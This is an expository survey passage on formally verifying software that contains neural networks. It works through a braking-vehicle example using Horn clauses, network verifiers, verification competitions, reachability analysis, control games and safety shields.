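*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) calls a ReLU unit inactive when it outputs zero and active when it outputs its input unchanged. Both cases use only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so linear real arithmetic can describe a whole ReLU network exactly. But each unit doubles the number of combinations of active and inactive units. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Some networks also use functions with exponentials, which linear arithmetic can't describe exactly.

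Now suppose the braking program has no guard, and its planner is a network with two units. The input is the distance d after the move, and all quantities are real numbers instead of integers:

```
h₁ = max(0, d − 10)
h₂ = max(0, d − 60)
u  = 0.5·h₁ − 0.5·h₂
```

The clauses for the whole program are:

```
(1)  d = 100 ∧ v = 0   →  Inv(d, v)

(2)  Inv(d, v) ∧ d′ = d − v ∧
     ( (d′ ≤ 10 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (d′ ≥ 10 ∧ h₁ = d′ − 10) ) ∧
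     ( (d′ ≤ 60 ∧ h₂ = 0) ∨ (d′ ≥ 60 ∧ h₂ = d′ − 60) ) ∧
     v′ = 0.5·h₁ − 0.5·h₂   →  Inv(d′, v′)

(3)  Inv(d, v) ∧ d − v < 0   →  false
```

Two units give four combinations, but only three are possible:

| First unit | Second unit | Distance | Proposed speed u |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | d ≤ 10 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 10 ≤ d ≤ 60 | 0.5·d − 5 |
| active | active | d ≥ 60 | 25 |
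| inactive | active | impossible | – |

The last combination is impossible because it would need d to be at most 10 and at least 60. In the other three, 0 ≤ u ≤ d holds for every d ≥ 0. The invariant from the original proof, 0 ≤ v ≤ d, therefore still satisfies every clause, so the program is safe without its guard. The vehicle never gets closer than 10 units. It passes through distances of 100, 75, 50, 30, 20 and 15, and from 50 onwards each move halves the remaining gap to 10.

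Checking this invariant involves only one pass through the loop, so only four combinations. A solver that looks for a failing run of ten passes has to consider up to 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, unless it can rule most out early. For a network with hundreds of units, even a single pass can be too much for a general-purpose solver.

### A contract proved separately

The safety proof depends only on 0 ≤ u ≤ d, not on the planner's exact speed at each distance. A separate tool can prove that bound for the network, and the clauses can then use that bound in place of the network. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how proofs about ordinary code use function contracts in the same way.

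Tools for verifying networks usually need a limited range of inputs, so suppose the contract covers only distances from 0 to 100. Clause (2) becomes:

```
(2)  Inv(d, v) ∧ d′ = d − v ∧ (0 ≤ d′ ≤ 100 → 0 ≤ v′ ≤ d′)   →  Inv(d′, v′)
```

The invariant now has to be 0 ≤ v ≤ d ≤ 100. The original proof could leave out the upper limit, but the contract guarantees nothing when d exceeds 100, so this proof must show that it never does. If engineers retrain the network, they have to prove the contract again, but the proof about the rest of the program still holds.

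A contract can also leave out facts that the safety proof needs. Suppose training had produced output weights of 1.5 and −1.5 instead of 0.5 and −0.5. At a distance of 60, the planner would then propose a speed of 75, so the contract is false. But the program is still safe, because the vehicle never stops at 60. It moves from 100 to 25, then to 2.5, and stays there. A solver could prove this program safe using the exact encoding, but to use a contract, someone would have to find a more detailed condition that is true of the network and strong enough for the proof.

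### How a network verifier works

Most of the best network verifiers combine two techniques. *Bounding* encloses the output between simple limits that are quick to compute. *Splitting* divides the problem into smaller ones when those limits are too loose. The two-unit planner is small enough to bound and split by hand for distances from 0 to 100.

The simplest limits treat each unit separately. On this range, h₁ lies between 0 and 90 and h₂ between 0 and 40, so u lies between −20 and 45. These limits are correct but prove neither half of the contract, because they don't reflect that both units depend on the same d.

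Straight-line bounds keep some of that connection. The graph of h₁ bends upwards at d = 10, so it lies on or below the straight line between its endpoints, which gives h₁ ≤ 0.9·d. Since h₂ is never negative, u ≤ 0.45·d, which proves u ≤ d without splitting.

For u ≥ 0, the verifier needs a line above h₂ and a line below h₁:

```
h₂ ≤ 0.4·d
h₁ ≥ α·(d − 10)      for any fixed α from 0 to 1
```

The choice of α matters. The resulting lower limit on u is −20 for α = 0, −5 for α = 1, and −2 for α = 0.4, which is the best value. Adjusting such slopes automatically is part of what α,β-CROWN does, the verifier that has won the last two yearly competitions. But −2 still doesn't prove u ≥ 0, so the verifier has to split the problem, for example on the second unit:

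- If it is inactive, h₂ = 0 and u = 0.5·h₁, which is never negative.
- If it is active, d is at least 60. The first unit must then be active too, so u = 25.

Both cases satisfy the contract, and the impossible fourth combination never comes up. In the second case, the split also narrowed the range of d, which settled the other unit. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses this effect systematically. The method, part of α,β-CROWN, uses the conditions from each split to shrink the range of inputs and tighten the limits on units throughout the network. On some tasks it reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, though in the worst case that number still grows exponentially.

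### What network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is the yearly competition for these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and a year later there were 13. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in about two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

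Splitting seems to account for much of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for violations and computes bounds but never splits. It proved 544 properties, though it also ran without the graphics processor that α,β-CROWN used.

The results for α,β-CROWN vary widely between sets of tasks:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Violation found | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
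| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 300 units. In the original verification, tasks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

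A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have far fewer parameters than VGGNet16 but more complicated functions, and their tasks left out every image that a basic method could already handle. In some VGGNet16 tasks, only a single pixel may change.

For the image classifiers, a proof usually shows that no small change to one particular image changes the label. It doesn't cover other images, so even a complete set of such proofs wouldn't give the braking program a contract for every distance. The traffic-sign results are also a concern for vehicle software, because α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 tasks and proved none of the others.

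The competition scores are not fully checked. When a tool reports a violation, it must supply an input that the organisers can test, but a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid violation. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks. The task designers had removed most images with violations, so a false proof there would be hard to notice.

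Two conventions matter when using a network verifier with a CHC solver. Each VNN-COMP task describes a violation, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds, whereas for the clauses used here "satisfiable" means that it holds. The competition's format also could not directly relate the output to the input, as in u ≤ d, until VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2026. Before then, researchers had to add a layer that passed the input through to the output.

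### From metres to network inputs

Networks learn best from numbers in a small range, so programs usually rescale the networks' inputs. Suppose the braking program divides d by 100 to get the network's input x, and multiplies the network's output y by 100 to get the speed u. The contract 0 ≤ u ≤ d then becomes 0 ≤ y ≤ x, which the network verifier has to prove.

If a programmer later changes the output factor from 100 to 120, both proofs are still correct, because the network still satisfies 0 ≤ y ≤ x and the program is still safe whenever 0 ≤ u ≤ d. But the network's bound no longer implies that 0 ≤ u ≤ d. At a distance of 100, the network may return 1, and the vehicle then moves 120 units.

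Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, call this problem the *embedding gap*. They divide a proof about a program with a network into three parts:

1. The program is safe with any component that meets the contract, stated in physical units.
2. The contract follows from a condition on the network's own inputs and outputs.
3. The trained network satisfies that condition.

A CHC solver can handle the first part, and a network verifier can handle the third. Neither is suited to the second part, because the conversion may involve arbitrary computation and the network may have tens of thousands of inputs with no obvious physical meaning.

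Vehicle is a language and compiler for this missing part. The user writes the contract once, in physical units, along with the conversion. The compiler turns it into queries for the network verifier Marabou, a training objective for the network, and a statement for the proof assistant Agda, which checks proofs that a person helps write. Without such a tool, someone would write the contract separately for each purpose and judge informally whether the versions agree.

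The researchers tested Vehicle on a simulated car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a changing crosswind. The controller is a network with three layers. It receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position and returns a change in sideways velocity. The requirement is that the car stays on the road if the wind never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. With p for the current reading, q for the previous one and y for the output, the contract is:

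```
−3.25 ≤ p ≤ 3.25  ∧  −3.25 ≤ q ≤ 3.25   →   −1.25 < y + 2·p − q < 1.25
```

The program rescales positions from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1, so 3.25 metres becomes (3.25 + 4) / 8 = 0.90625. Vehicle's compiler produces two queries, one for each way to violate the contract. With x₀ and x₁ for the rescaled readings, the first is:

```
0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625  ∧  0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625  ∧  16·x₀ − 8·x₁ + y ≤ 2.75
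```

Few readers would recognise this as a statement about staying on a road, so a mistake in a handwritten version could easily go unnoticed. Marabou showed that neither query has a solution. A separate Agda proof, by induction over time steps, showed that any controller that meets the contract keeps the car on the road. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

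Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy. Vehicle can verify only linear conditions, and it treats the network's arithmetic as exact. Agda also has to accept Marabou's result without checking it. The need for a contract is a bigger limitation, because often nobody can write one for a network that processes camera images.

One way around this is to put a second network in front of the first. In one set of VNN-COMP tasks, a generator network takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws the camera image. Another network estimates the distance from that image. Together they form a single network with five inputs, and the contract is that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. Of the 21 tasks, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found violations in 12. Each proof covers only a small range of distances and surroundings, and only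 images that the generator can draw, which may differ from real camera images.

### Rules extracted from a network

The fourth option replaces the network with a list of if-then rules that imitate it. *Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving* (Beyene and Sahu, 2022) applies this approach to a simulated self-driving car. An existing tool extracts the rules, a Java program translates them into clauses, and a CHC solver searches for a solution. Beyene and Sahu chose this approach partly because exact verification was slow, citing a time of about 14 hours to verify one property of a network with 300 ReLU units. The ACAS Xu results show that this reason is now much weaker.

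The same clauses can explain the network's decisions. The unknown relation then describes all the inputs that lead to a particular decision. It must cover every rule that gives this decision and not overlap with any rule that gives another. For the two-unit planner, the explanation of "stay still" would be d ≤ 10.

The car drives in CARLA, an open simulator of city traffic. Its network takes an image from a front camera and predicts points for the car to steer towards, and a simple controller turns these into steering, throttle and braking. Beyene and Sahu simplified this considerably for the rules. In place of the image, the rules use the car's position, speed and direction and the positions of other vehicles within four metres. Their only output is the desired speed. The clauses move the car at that speed for one time step, while each other vehicle may move to any position within a set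 distance. The proof treats driving as a game between the car and the other vehicles. There were four scenarios:

| Scenario | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Result | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight driving | 2,065 | 14.5 | unsat | 123 |
| One turn | 1,382 | 13.8 | sat | 574 |
| Several turns | 12,414 | 20.5 | unsat | 730 |
| Full routes with traffic | 5,661 | 17.4 | sat | 2,575 |

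The experiment shows that a CHC solver can process thousands of extracted rules in under an hour. The number of rules doesn't explain the differences in processing time, since the scenario with the fewest rules took more than four times as long as straight driving.

The implications for safety are much less clear because the paper doesn't explain whether "sat" means safe or unsafe, and the pattern of results doesn't show which is meant. If "sat" means safe, the car is safe in traffic but not when driving straight, and if it means unsafe, the car fails with one turn but not with several.

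The safety condition is also odd as printed. It requires the angle between the paths of two vehicles to be at least 60°, and also rules out an angle of at most 15° combined with a short distance. The first requirement already excludes those smaller angles, so the distance between the vehicles has no effect. This may be a misprint, but the paper's results depend on which condition the solver received.

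The largest gap is between the rules and the network. Beyene and Sahu do not report how often the two agree, and a mismatch can cause a false alarm or hide a real error. Suppose an extraction tool describes the two-unit planner with the rule u = 12.5 for all distances between 10 and 60. At a distance of 11, the rule makes the vehicle pass the obstacle, although the network proposes a speed of only 0.5. If the rule instead gave a speed of 5, it would satisfy 0 ≤ u ≤ d on this range even if the network proposed 40 at a distance of 11.

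Rules that give a range of outputs could avoid the second kind of error. For example, "if d is between 10 and 60, then u is between 0 and 25" is true of the planner, and a network verifier could prove it. Each rule would then be a contract, and the safety proof would apply to the real network. This rule is too loose to prove u ≤ d, so the extraction tool would need to divide the range of d further. But in the CARLA experiment, a network verifier couldn't check the rules as they stand, because they describe positions and the network takes an image.

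### Checking the code around a network

Some errors in machine-learning software have nothing to do with the values a network computes. For example, a network may expect 15 input numbers, which a program collects from five sensors that supply three numbers each. With i for the number of sensors read so far and k for the length of the list, the clauses are:

```
i = 0 ∧ k = 0                 →  Len(i, k)
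Len(i, k) ∧ i < 5             →  Len(i + 1, k + 3)
Len(i, k) ∧ i ≥ 5 ∧ k ≠ 15    →  false
```

The condition "k = 3·i and i ≤ 5" is a solution, so the list always has the right length. The clauses don't depend on the sensor readings or the network's weights, so this check would be just as easy for a network with billions of parameters.

The same idea works for *tensors*, the multidimensional arrays that networks use. For instance, multiplying two matrices requires the first to have as many columns as the second has rows. A *refinement type* can record such a condition in a variable's type, and a CHC solver can infer the conditions that a programmer leaves out. Vehicle also tracks tensor dimensions in its types, but it uses its own type checker rather than a CHC solver.

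An ordinary program verifier can also take the network's code as input. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 verification tasks in plain C and uses them to test eight general software verifiers. The tasks range from single functions and layers to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Unlike the exact encoding above, they include the rounding that occurs in computer arithmetic.

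## Can a controller and its physical surroundings be proved safe for all time?

The two-unit planner from the previous section meets the contract 0 ≤ u ≤ d, and the braking program is safe with it even without a guard. That proof assumes that the vehicle can drop to any speed in one pass. Suppose instead that the brakes can lower the speed by at most 1 per pass, so the last line of the program becomes v := max(u, v − 1). The network still meets its contract, but the vehicle now passes the obstacle:

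| Distance after the move | Speed proposed | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 20 | 24 |
| 26 | 8 | 23 |
| 3 | 0 | 22 |
| −19 | the assertion fails | |

No test of the network alone could reveal this, because only the brakes have changed. More generally, Mitsch says in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that guarantees about an autonomous system depend on how its network interacts with the surroundings. The proof has to cover the closed loop. It can either follow the possible states forwards for a fixed time or use an inductive invariant, which covers runs of any length.

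### Following the loop for a limited time

*Reachability analysis* computes the set of states the system can be in after one step, then uses that set to compute the states after two steps, and so on. The exact sets soon become too complicated, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes. Any unreachable states in these shapes carry over into the next step.

The original braking program, with its instant brakes, shows how quickly this can go wrong. Between 10 and 60 units from the obstacle, the two-unit planner proposes 0.5·d − 5, so the next distance is 0.5·d + 5. The range of possible distances halves with each pass. But a tool that stores a separate range for each variable gets wider and wider ranges:

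| Passes | Real range of d | Computed range of v | Computed range of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 30 | – | 20 to 30 |
| 1 | 15 to 20 | 5 to 10 | 10 to 25 |
| 2 | 12.5 to 15 | 0 to 7.5 | 2.5 to 25 |
| 3 | 11.25 to 12.5 | 0 to 7.5 | −5 to 25 |

After three passes the tool raises a false alarm because it has subtracted the highest speed from the shortest distance, although the planner never combines the two. Better tools use shapes that keep some of the connection between variables, but they also accumulate errors. According to Mitsch, this limits guarantees in practice to a few seconds, too short to support conclusions about a flight of several hours.

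The ARCH competition tests such tools every year on networks that control physical systems described by differential equations. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give results for four tools on 12 problems. For three of the tools, the table shows how long a proof took on some of these problems:

| Problem | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
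| Car behind a braking car | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring | 20 s | 9 s | 3 s | 66 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | no proof | – | no proof |

In the first problem, the car in front starts to brake, and the tool must show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The car in front loses less than a third of its speed in that time, so the proof ends long before that car could stop. In the docking problem, the permitted speed falls as the spacecraft gets closer. In simulations, the controller appears to obey this limit, but the set CORA computes grows too large to prove this.

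The two robot controllers show that training can make a network much easier to verify. But all the networks are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. Progress has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 problems as the year before, and the four returning tools settled essentially the same ones, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some.

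None of these tools uses Horn clauses. A CHC solver could extend the proof to all time by finding an invariant, but it has no built-in way to handle differential equations.

### Analysing the code and the network together

In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues study a system, Racetrack, whose surroundings are also a program. About 400 lines of C move a vehicle across a grid, and a network with 64 units in each hidden layer chooses the vehicle's acceleration. The vehicle must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle.

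The method is *abstract interpretation*, which runs a program on descriptions of whole sets of values. When the analysis of the C code reaches the call to the network, it passes the set of possible inputs to a network analyser and continues with the set of outputs it gets back. Racetrack's basic version has no guard to catch a bad choice, and without this step, when the researchers allowed the network any output, the analysis could prove neither that the vehicle avoids a crash nor that it reaches the goal.

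The conversion between the two analysers must also be precise. Suppose the network can choose only directions 1 and 7. If the program analyser can store only one range, it must allow every direction from 1 to 7, and one of those may lead into a wall. Christakis and colleagues therefore used a representation that can combine several ranges.

The experiments covered 26 variants with different maps, amounts of training and sources of random disturbance. In some, the controller also reversed the acceleration if it predicted a crash. With well-trained networks and the mildest disturbance, the analysis proved that the vehicle reaches the goal from the vast majority of starting cells on all three maps, the largest of which had 45 × 50 cells. The analysis took an average of 12 to 19 minutes per starting cell. Stronger disturbances reduced the number of proofs.

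Every run ends after at most 50 moves, so these proofs also cover only a limited time. A translator could turn the C code into Horn clauses, but someone would first have to choose a description of the network, whereas this analysis works out the relevant inputs as it runs. However, a CHC solver with an exact encoding of the network could produce a derivation for a real crash, while abstract interpretation reports only possible crashes, which may be false alarms.

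### The distance needed to stop

For the braking vehicle with weak brakes, an invariant can cover unlimited time. All quantities are whole numbers again. At the top of the loop, the vehicle is about to move v units. If it then brakes as hard as it can, it moves v − 1 units on the next pass, then v − 2, and so on down to 1. The total distance it needs is

```
v + (v − 1) + … + 1  =  v(v + 1)/2
```

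If the remaining distance d is less than v(v + 1)/2, the vehicle will pass the obstacle whatever the guard does, so any invariant that proves safety must exclude such states.

The old guard, which accepts any speed up to d, is too permissive. At a distance of 100 it accepts a speed of 14, which needs 105 units to stop, so the vehicle passes the obstacle while still moving at speed 3. The new guard has to check the stopping distance of the proposed speed:

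```
    if u < 0 or u(u + 1)/2 > d: u := 0     the guard
    v := max(u, v − 1)                     the brakes
```

Setting u to 0 now means braking as hard as possible, since the vehicle can no longer stop instantly. At a distance of 100, the highest speed the guard allows is 13, from which the vehicle needs 91 units to stop.

The condition "v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v(v + 1)/2" is an inductive invariant:

- It holds at the start, where d = 100 and v = 0.
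- After a move, the remaining distance d − v is at least v(v + 1)/2 − v = v(v − 1)/2. This is never negative, so the assertion holds.
- The same amount, v(v − 1)/2, is exactly what the vehicle needs to stop from speed v − 1. The new speed is either v − 1, a proposal that the guard has checked, or 0, so there is always enough room.

The proof holds for any number of passes and, as before, for every planner. It depends on the brakes reducing the speed by 1 whenever the program signals them to, which they might not do on an icy road.

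### Why linear arithmetic struggles with braking

The new invariant contains v multiplied by itself, which linear arithmetic cannot express. But if the speed never exceeds some whole number V, the condition is equivalent to V linear ones:

```
d ≥ k·v − k(k − 1)/2      for k = 1, 2, …, V
```

For k up to v, the right-hand side is the distance the vehicle covers in k passes of full braking. For speeds up to 4, the conditions are:

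| Speed v | k = 1: v | k = 2: 2v − 1 | k = 3: 3v − 3 | k = 4: 4v − 6 | v(v + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

In every row, the largest of the four linear values equals the stopping distance. To see why this works for any V, subtract the linear value from the stopping distance:

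```
v(v + 1)/2 − (k·v − k(k − 1)/2)  =  (v − k)(v − k + 1)/2
```

The right-hand side is half the product of two consecutive whole numbers, so it is never negative, and no linear condition requires more than the stopping distance. The difference is 0 when k = v, or when k = 1 if the vehicle is stationary, so one of the conditions always requires exactly the stopping distance.

A solver that works backwards from the bad states can find these conditions one at a time. Excluding the states from which the next move fails gives the condition for k = 1. Excluding the states that lead to those gives the condition for k = 2, and so on. From a starting distance of 100, the guard never accepts a speed above 13, so 13 conditions are enough. Some of them are redundant, but the number needed still grows in proportion to the top speed.

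If the starting distance can be any whole number, the speed has no limit and no finite list is enough. The clauses are then satisfiable but have no model in linear arithmetic, as with the earlier program that builds up squares. The guard's test also contains a product, so a solver limited to linear arithmetic couldn't handle clause (2) unless a list of linear conditions replaced the test.

Braking in a straight line is about the simplest motion a vehicle can make. Steering adds sines and cosines of the vehicle's angle to the equations, which makes a safety proof even harder.

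### What happens between time steps

The braking program changes the speed instantly and then holds it for a whole pass, whereas a real vehicle slows down continuously. If the vehicle's speed falls evenly by 1 per pass, it needs v²/2 units to stop. The stopping distance in the program is v(v + 1)/2, which is v/2 too long and therefore errs on the safe side. In a program that lowered the speed before each move, the distance would be v(v − 1)/2, which is v/2 too short. At speed 13, the real vehicle needs 84.5 units, compared with 91 in the first program and 78 in the second. A safety proof about the second program could therefore be correct even though the real vehicle hits the obstacle.

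Collisions can also happen between a program's checks. A robot that moves 3 units per step goes from position 0 to position 3, so a check at the end of each step misses an obstacle between 1 and 2. Racetrack avoids this by checking the whole path from the old position to the new one.

A clause can do the same if it includes the time t since the last step as a variable. With real numbers and a constant speed during each pass, the goal becomes:

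```
Inv(d, v) ∧ 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 ∧ d − v·t < 0   →  false
```

Clauses hold for all values of their variables, so this one covers every instant of the pass. But it contains the product v·t, and it works only because the position at time t has a simple formula. The solutions of many differential equations have no such formula.

Whether a controller is safe can also depend on how often it updates its output. In one ARCH problem, a pendulum starts at a tilt of between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright. Within half a second, a network must bring the tilt to between 0 and 1 radian (about 57°), then keep it in that range for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the network succeeds if it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the output as changing continuously, and it found a run that fails under that assumption.

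### Controller and surroundings as two players

In the braking example, a person worked out the guard and the proof only confirmed it. A solver can also search for a controller. The problem is then like a game in which the surroundings and the controller take turns. The proof must show that after *every* move by the surroundings, there *exists* a good reply by the controller.

Beyene, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2014), in *A Constraint-Based Approach to Solving Games on Infinite Graphs*, turn this idea into a proof rule. For the vehicle with weak brakes, the rule gives:

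```
d = 100 ∧ v = 0           →  Inv(d, v)
Inv(d, v) ∧ d′ = d − v    →  d′ ≥ 0 ∧ ∃v′ ( v′ ≥ 0 ∧ v′ ≥ v − 1 ∧ Inv(d′, v′) )
Inv(d, v)                 →  d ≥ 0
```

The sign ∃ means "there exists". In this example the surroundings have only one possible move. If they had a choice, such as how far a pedestrian steps into the road, that choice would be another variable on the left of the arrow, and the rule would have to hold for all its values. Beyene and colleagues prove that the rule is sound. They also prove that, if the language for invariants is expressive enough, a suitable invariant exists whenever the controller can win. They give similar rules for reaching a goal and for more general requirements over time.

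The second line is not a constrained Horn clause because its head contains "exists". Their tool replaces the "exists" with another unknown relation that describes the controller's choice. The user supplies a template for this relation, such as "change the speed by some fixed amount, but never below 0". The tool fills in the template and passes the resulting ordinary clauses to a Horn-clause solver. If the solver finds a derivation of "false", the tool uses the derivation to rule out that way of filling in the template and tries another.

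Beyene and colleagues' main test is a game in which Cinderella's stepmother pours one unit of water per round into five buckets arranged in a circle. Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets, and she loses if any bucket ever overflows. If each bucket holds less than 1.5 units, the stepmother can win in two rounds by first pouring half a unit into each of two buckets that aren't neighbours. Cinderella can empty only one of them, and the stepmother then makes the other overflow by adding a full unit. If the buckets hold 3 units or more, Cinderella wins by working her way around the circle. Between these sizes the game is much harder, and the researchers thought it unrealistic to find strategies without hints from a person.

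Faella and Parlato (2023), in *Reachability Games Modulo Theories with a Bounded Safety Player*, avoid both the "exists" and the template when the player who must stay safe has only a fixed number of possible replies. Their clauses describe the states from which that player loses. Suppose the controller can lower the speed by 1, keep it or raise it by 1:

```
d − v ≤ −1                                                   →  Lost(d, v)

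d′ = d − v ∧ Lost(d′, max(0, v − 1)) ∧
     Lost(d′, v) ∧ Lost(d′, v + 1)                           →  Lost(d, v)

d = 100 ∧ v = 0 ∧ Lost(d, v)                                 →  false
```

A state is lost if the next move passes the obstacle, or if all of the controller's three replies lead to lost states. These rules are ordinary non-linear Horn clauses, and they are satisfiable exactly when the controller can avoid the obstacle forever. Faella and Parlato used Z3 to solve the hardest versions of the Cinderella game more than ten times as fast as the best earlier method. But this encoding doesn't work for a steering angle that can take any real value, and deciding who wins is undecidable in general.

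A solver may also return a useless controller. One solution for Lost is d < v(v + 1)/2, which gives the guard derived earlier. Another is "v ≥ 1 or d < 0", which counts every moving vehicle as lost. It satisfies all three clauses because a stationary vehicle can stay where it is. One remedy is to require the controller to reach a goal. Rybalchenko's clauses for this case contain a second unknown relation, which connects each round to the next. This relation must not allow an endless sequence of rounds, so the controller has to make progress.

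Classical algorithms for such games add lost states round by round. For the braking vehicle, this gives the linear conditions for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and never finishes if the speed has no limit. *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration* (2024) reports that classical algorithms fail to terminate on many infinite-state games and adds a form of acceleration to help them terminate.

### A verified program as a shield

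Few systems have a safety rule as simple as a stopping distance. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, generate the rule and the fallback automatically from a trained network:

1. A random search finds a simple program that imitates the network. For a pendulum balanced upright, with angle η and angular speed ω, one such program returned −12.05·η − 5.87·ω.
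2. A solver looks for a polynomial E that is at most 0 in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and never increases from one time step to the next. The condition E ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant for the program.
3. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the method tries again with fewer starting states. It later adds further branches to the program until all starting states are covered.
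4. While the system runs, the *shield* predicts where the network's next action would lead. If E ≤ 0 would still hold, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the program's action replaces it.

The new guard in the braking program is a shield in the same sense. Its invariant is d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 and its fallback is full braking.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control systems in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven of them the network never failed and the shield never intervened. These are the other eight:

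| System | Unsafe runs without the shield | Interventions by the shield | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6% |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 10% |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 6% |
| Car between two canals | 61 | 236 | 5% |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 9% |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 3% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6% |
| Oscillator with a filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21% |

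The shield prevented every failure. Even for the oscillator, it replaced fewer than 2% of the network's five million decisions, though about a quarter of those replacements were unnecessary. In the canal problem, the car also reached a steady state sooner with the shielded network, after an average of 146 steps compared with 514 for the simple program alone.

A shield is also quicker to replace than a network. When the researchers added an obstacle to the canal problem, they generated a new shield in under seven minutes, while training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes. But the old network was poorly suited to the new task, and the shield had to intervene 108,320 times.

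The proofs cover unlimited time, but only for motion in discrete steps. Zhu and colleagues use Euler's method, which assumes the rate of change stays constant during each step, and they acknowledge that it can be a poor approximation for strongly non-linear systems. All the runs were simulations, so they don't show whether the equations describe a real machine.

The conditions on E are a stricter form of the three clauses for an inductive invariant, but Zhu and colleagues don't use a CHC solver. They fix the polynomial's degree, usually at 4, and use an optimisation tool to find the coefficients. If the tool finds none, they can't tell whether the program is unsafe or the degree is too low. A CHC solver could sometimes settle this by producing a derivation that shows the program is unsafe. However, the conditions involve polynomials over real numbers, which solvers built around linear arithmetic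 handle poorly.

### Proving the network itself safe for all time

A shield can keep a system safe when its network is unsafe, but it doesn't show whether the network is safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method for proving that the network itself is safe, with continuous motion and no time limit. VerSAILLE starts from a *control envelope*, which describes all the actions a controller may take in each state. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking and permits other accelerations only under certain conditions.

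The first part of the proof shows that the car never crashes if its controller stays within the envelope. It uses *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for programs that contain differential equations, including equations whose solutions have no formula. The second part shows that in every state covered by the invariant, the network chooses an action that the envelope permits. For the braking vehicle, whenever enough distance remains to stop from speed v − 1, the network would have to propose either full braking or a speed u with u(u + 1)/2 ≤ d.

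This second part is a contract, like those in the previous section, but it comes from the proof about the closed loop. It is also usually curved, and standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The researchers' second method, Mosaic, bridges this gap:

1. It encloses each curve between straight segments.
2. It divides the inputs into regions, so that a standard verifier can check each region against linear conditions without repeating work.
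3. If the verifier finds a violation, Mosaic identifies the surrounding region in which the network behaves like a single linear function.
4. An SMT solver then checks that region against the original curve, to find out whether the violation is real or a result of the straight segments.

The last step is feasible because the formula's only variables are the network's inputs, and a controller may have just a few. The researchers base their estimate of the running time on a method that takes doubly exponential time in the number of variables.

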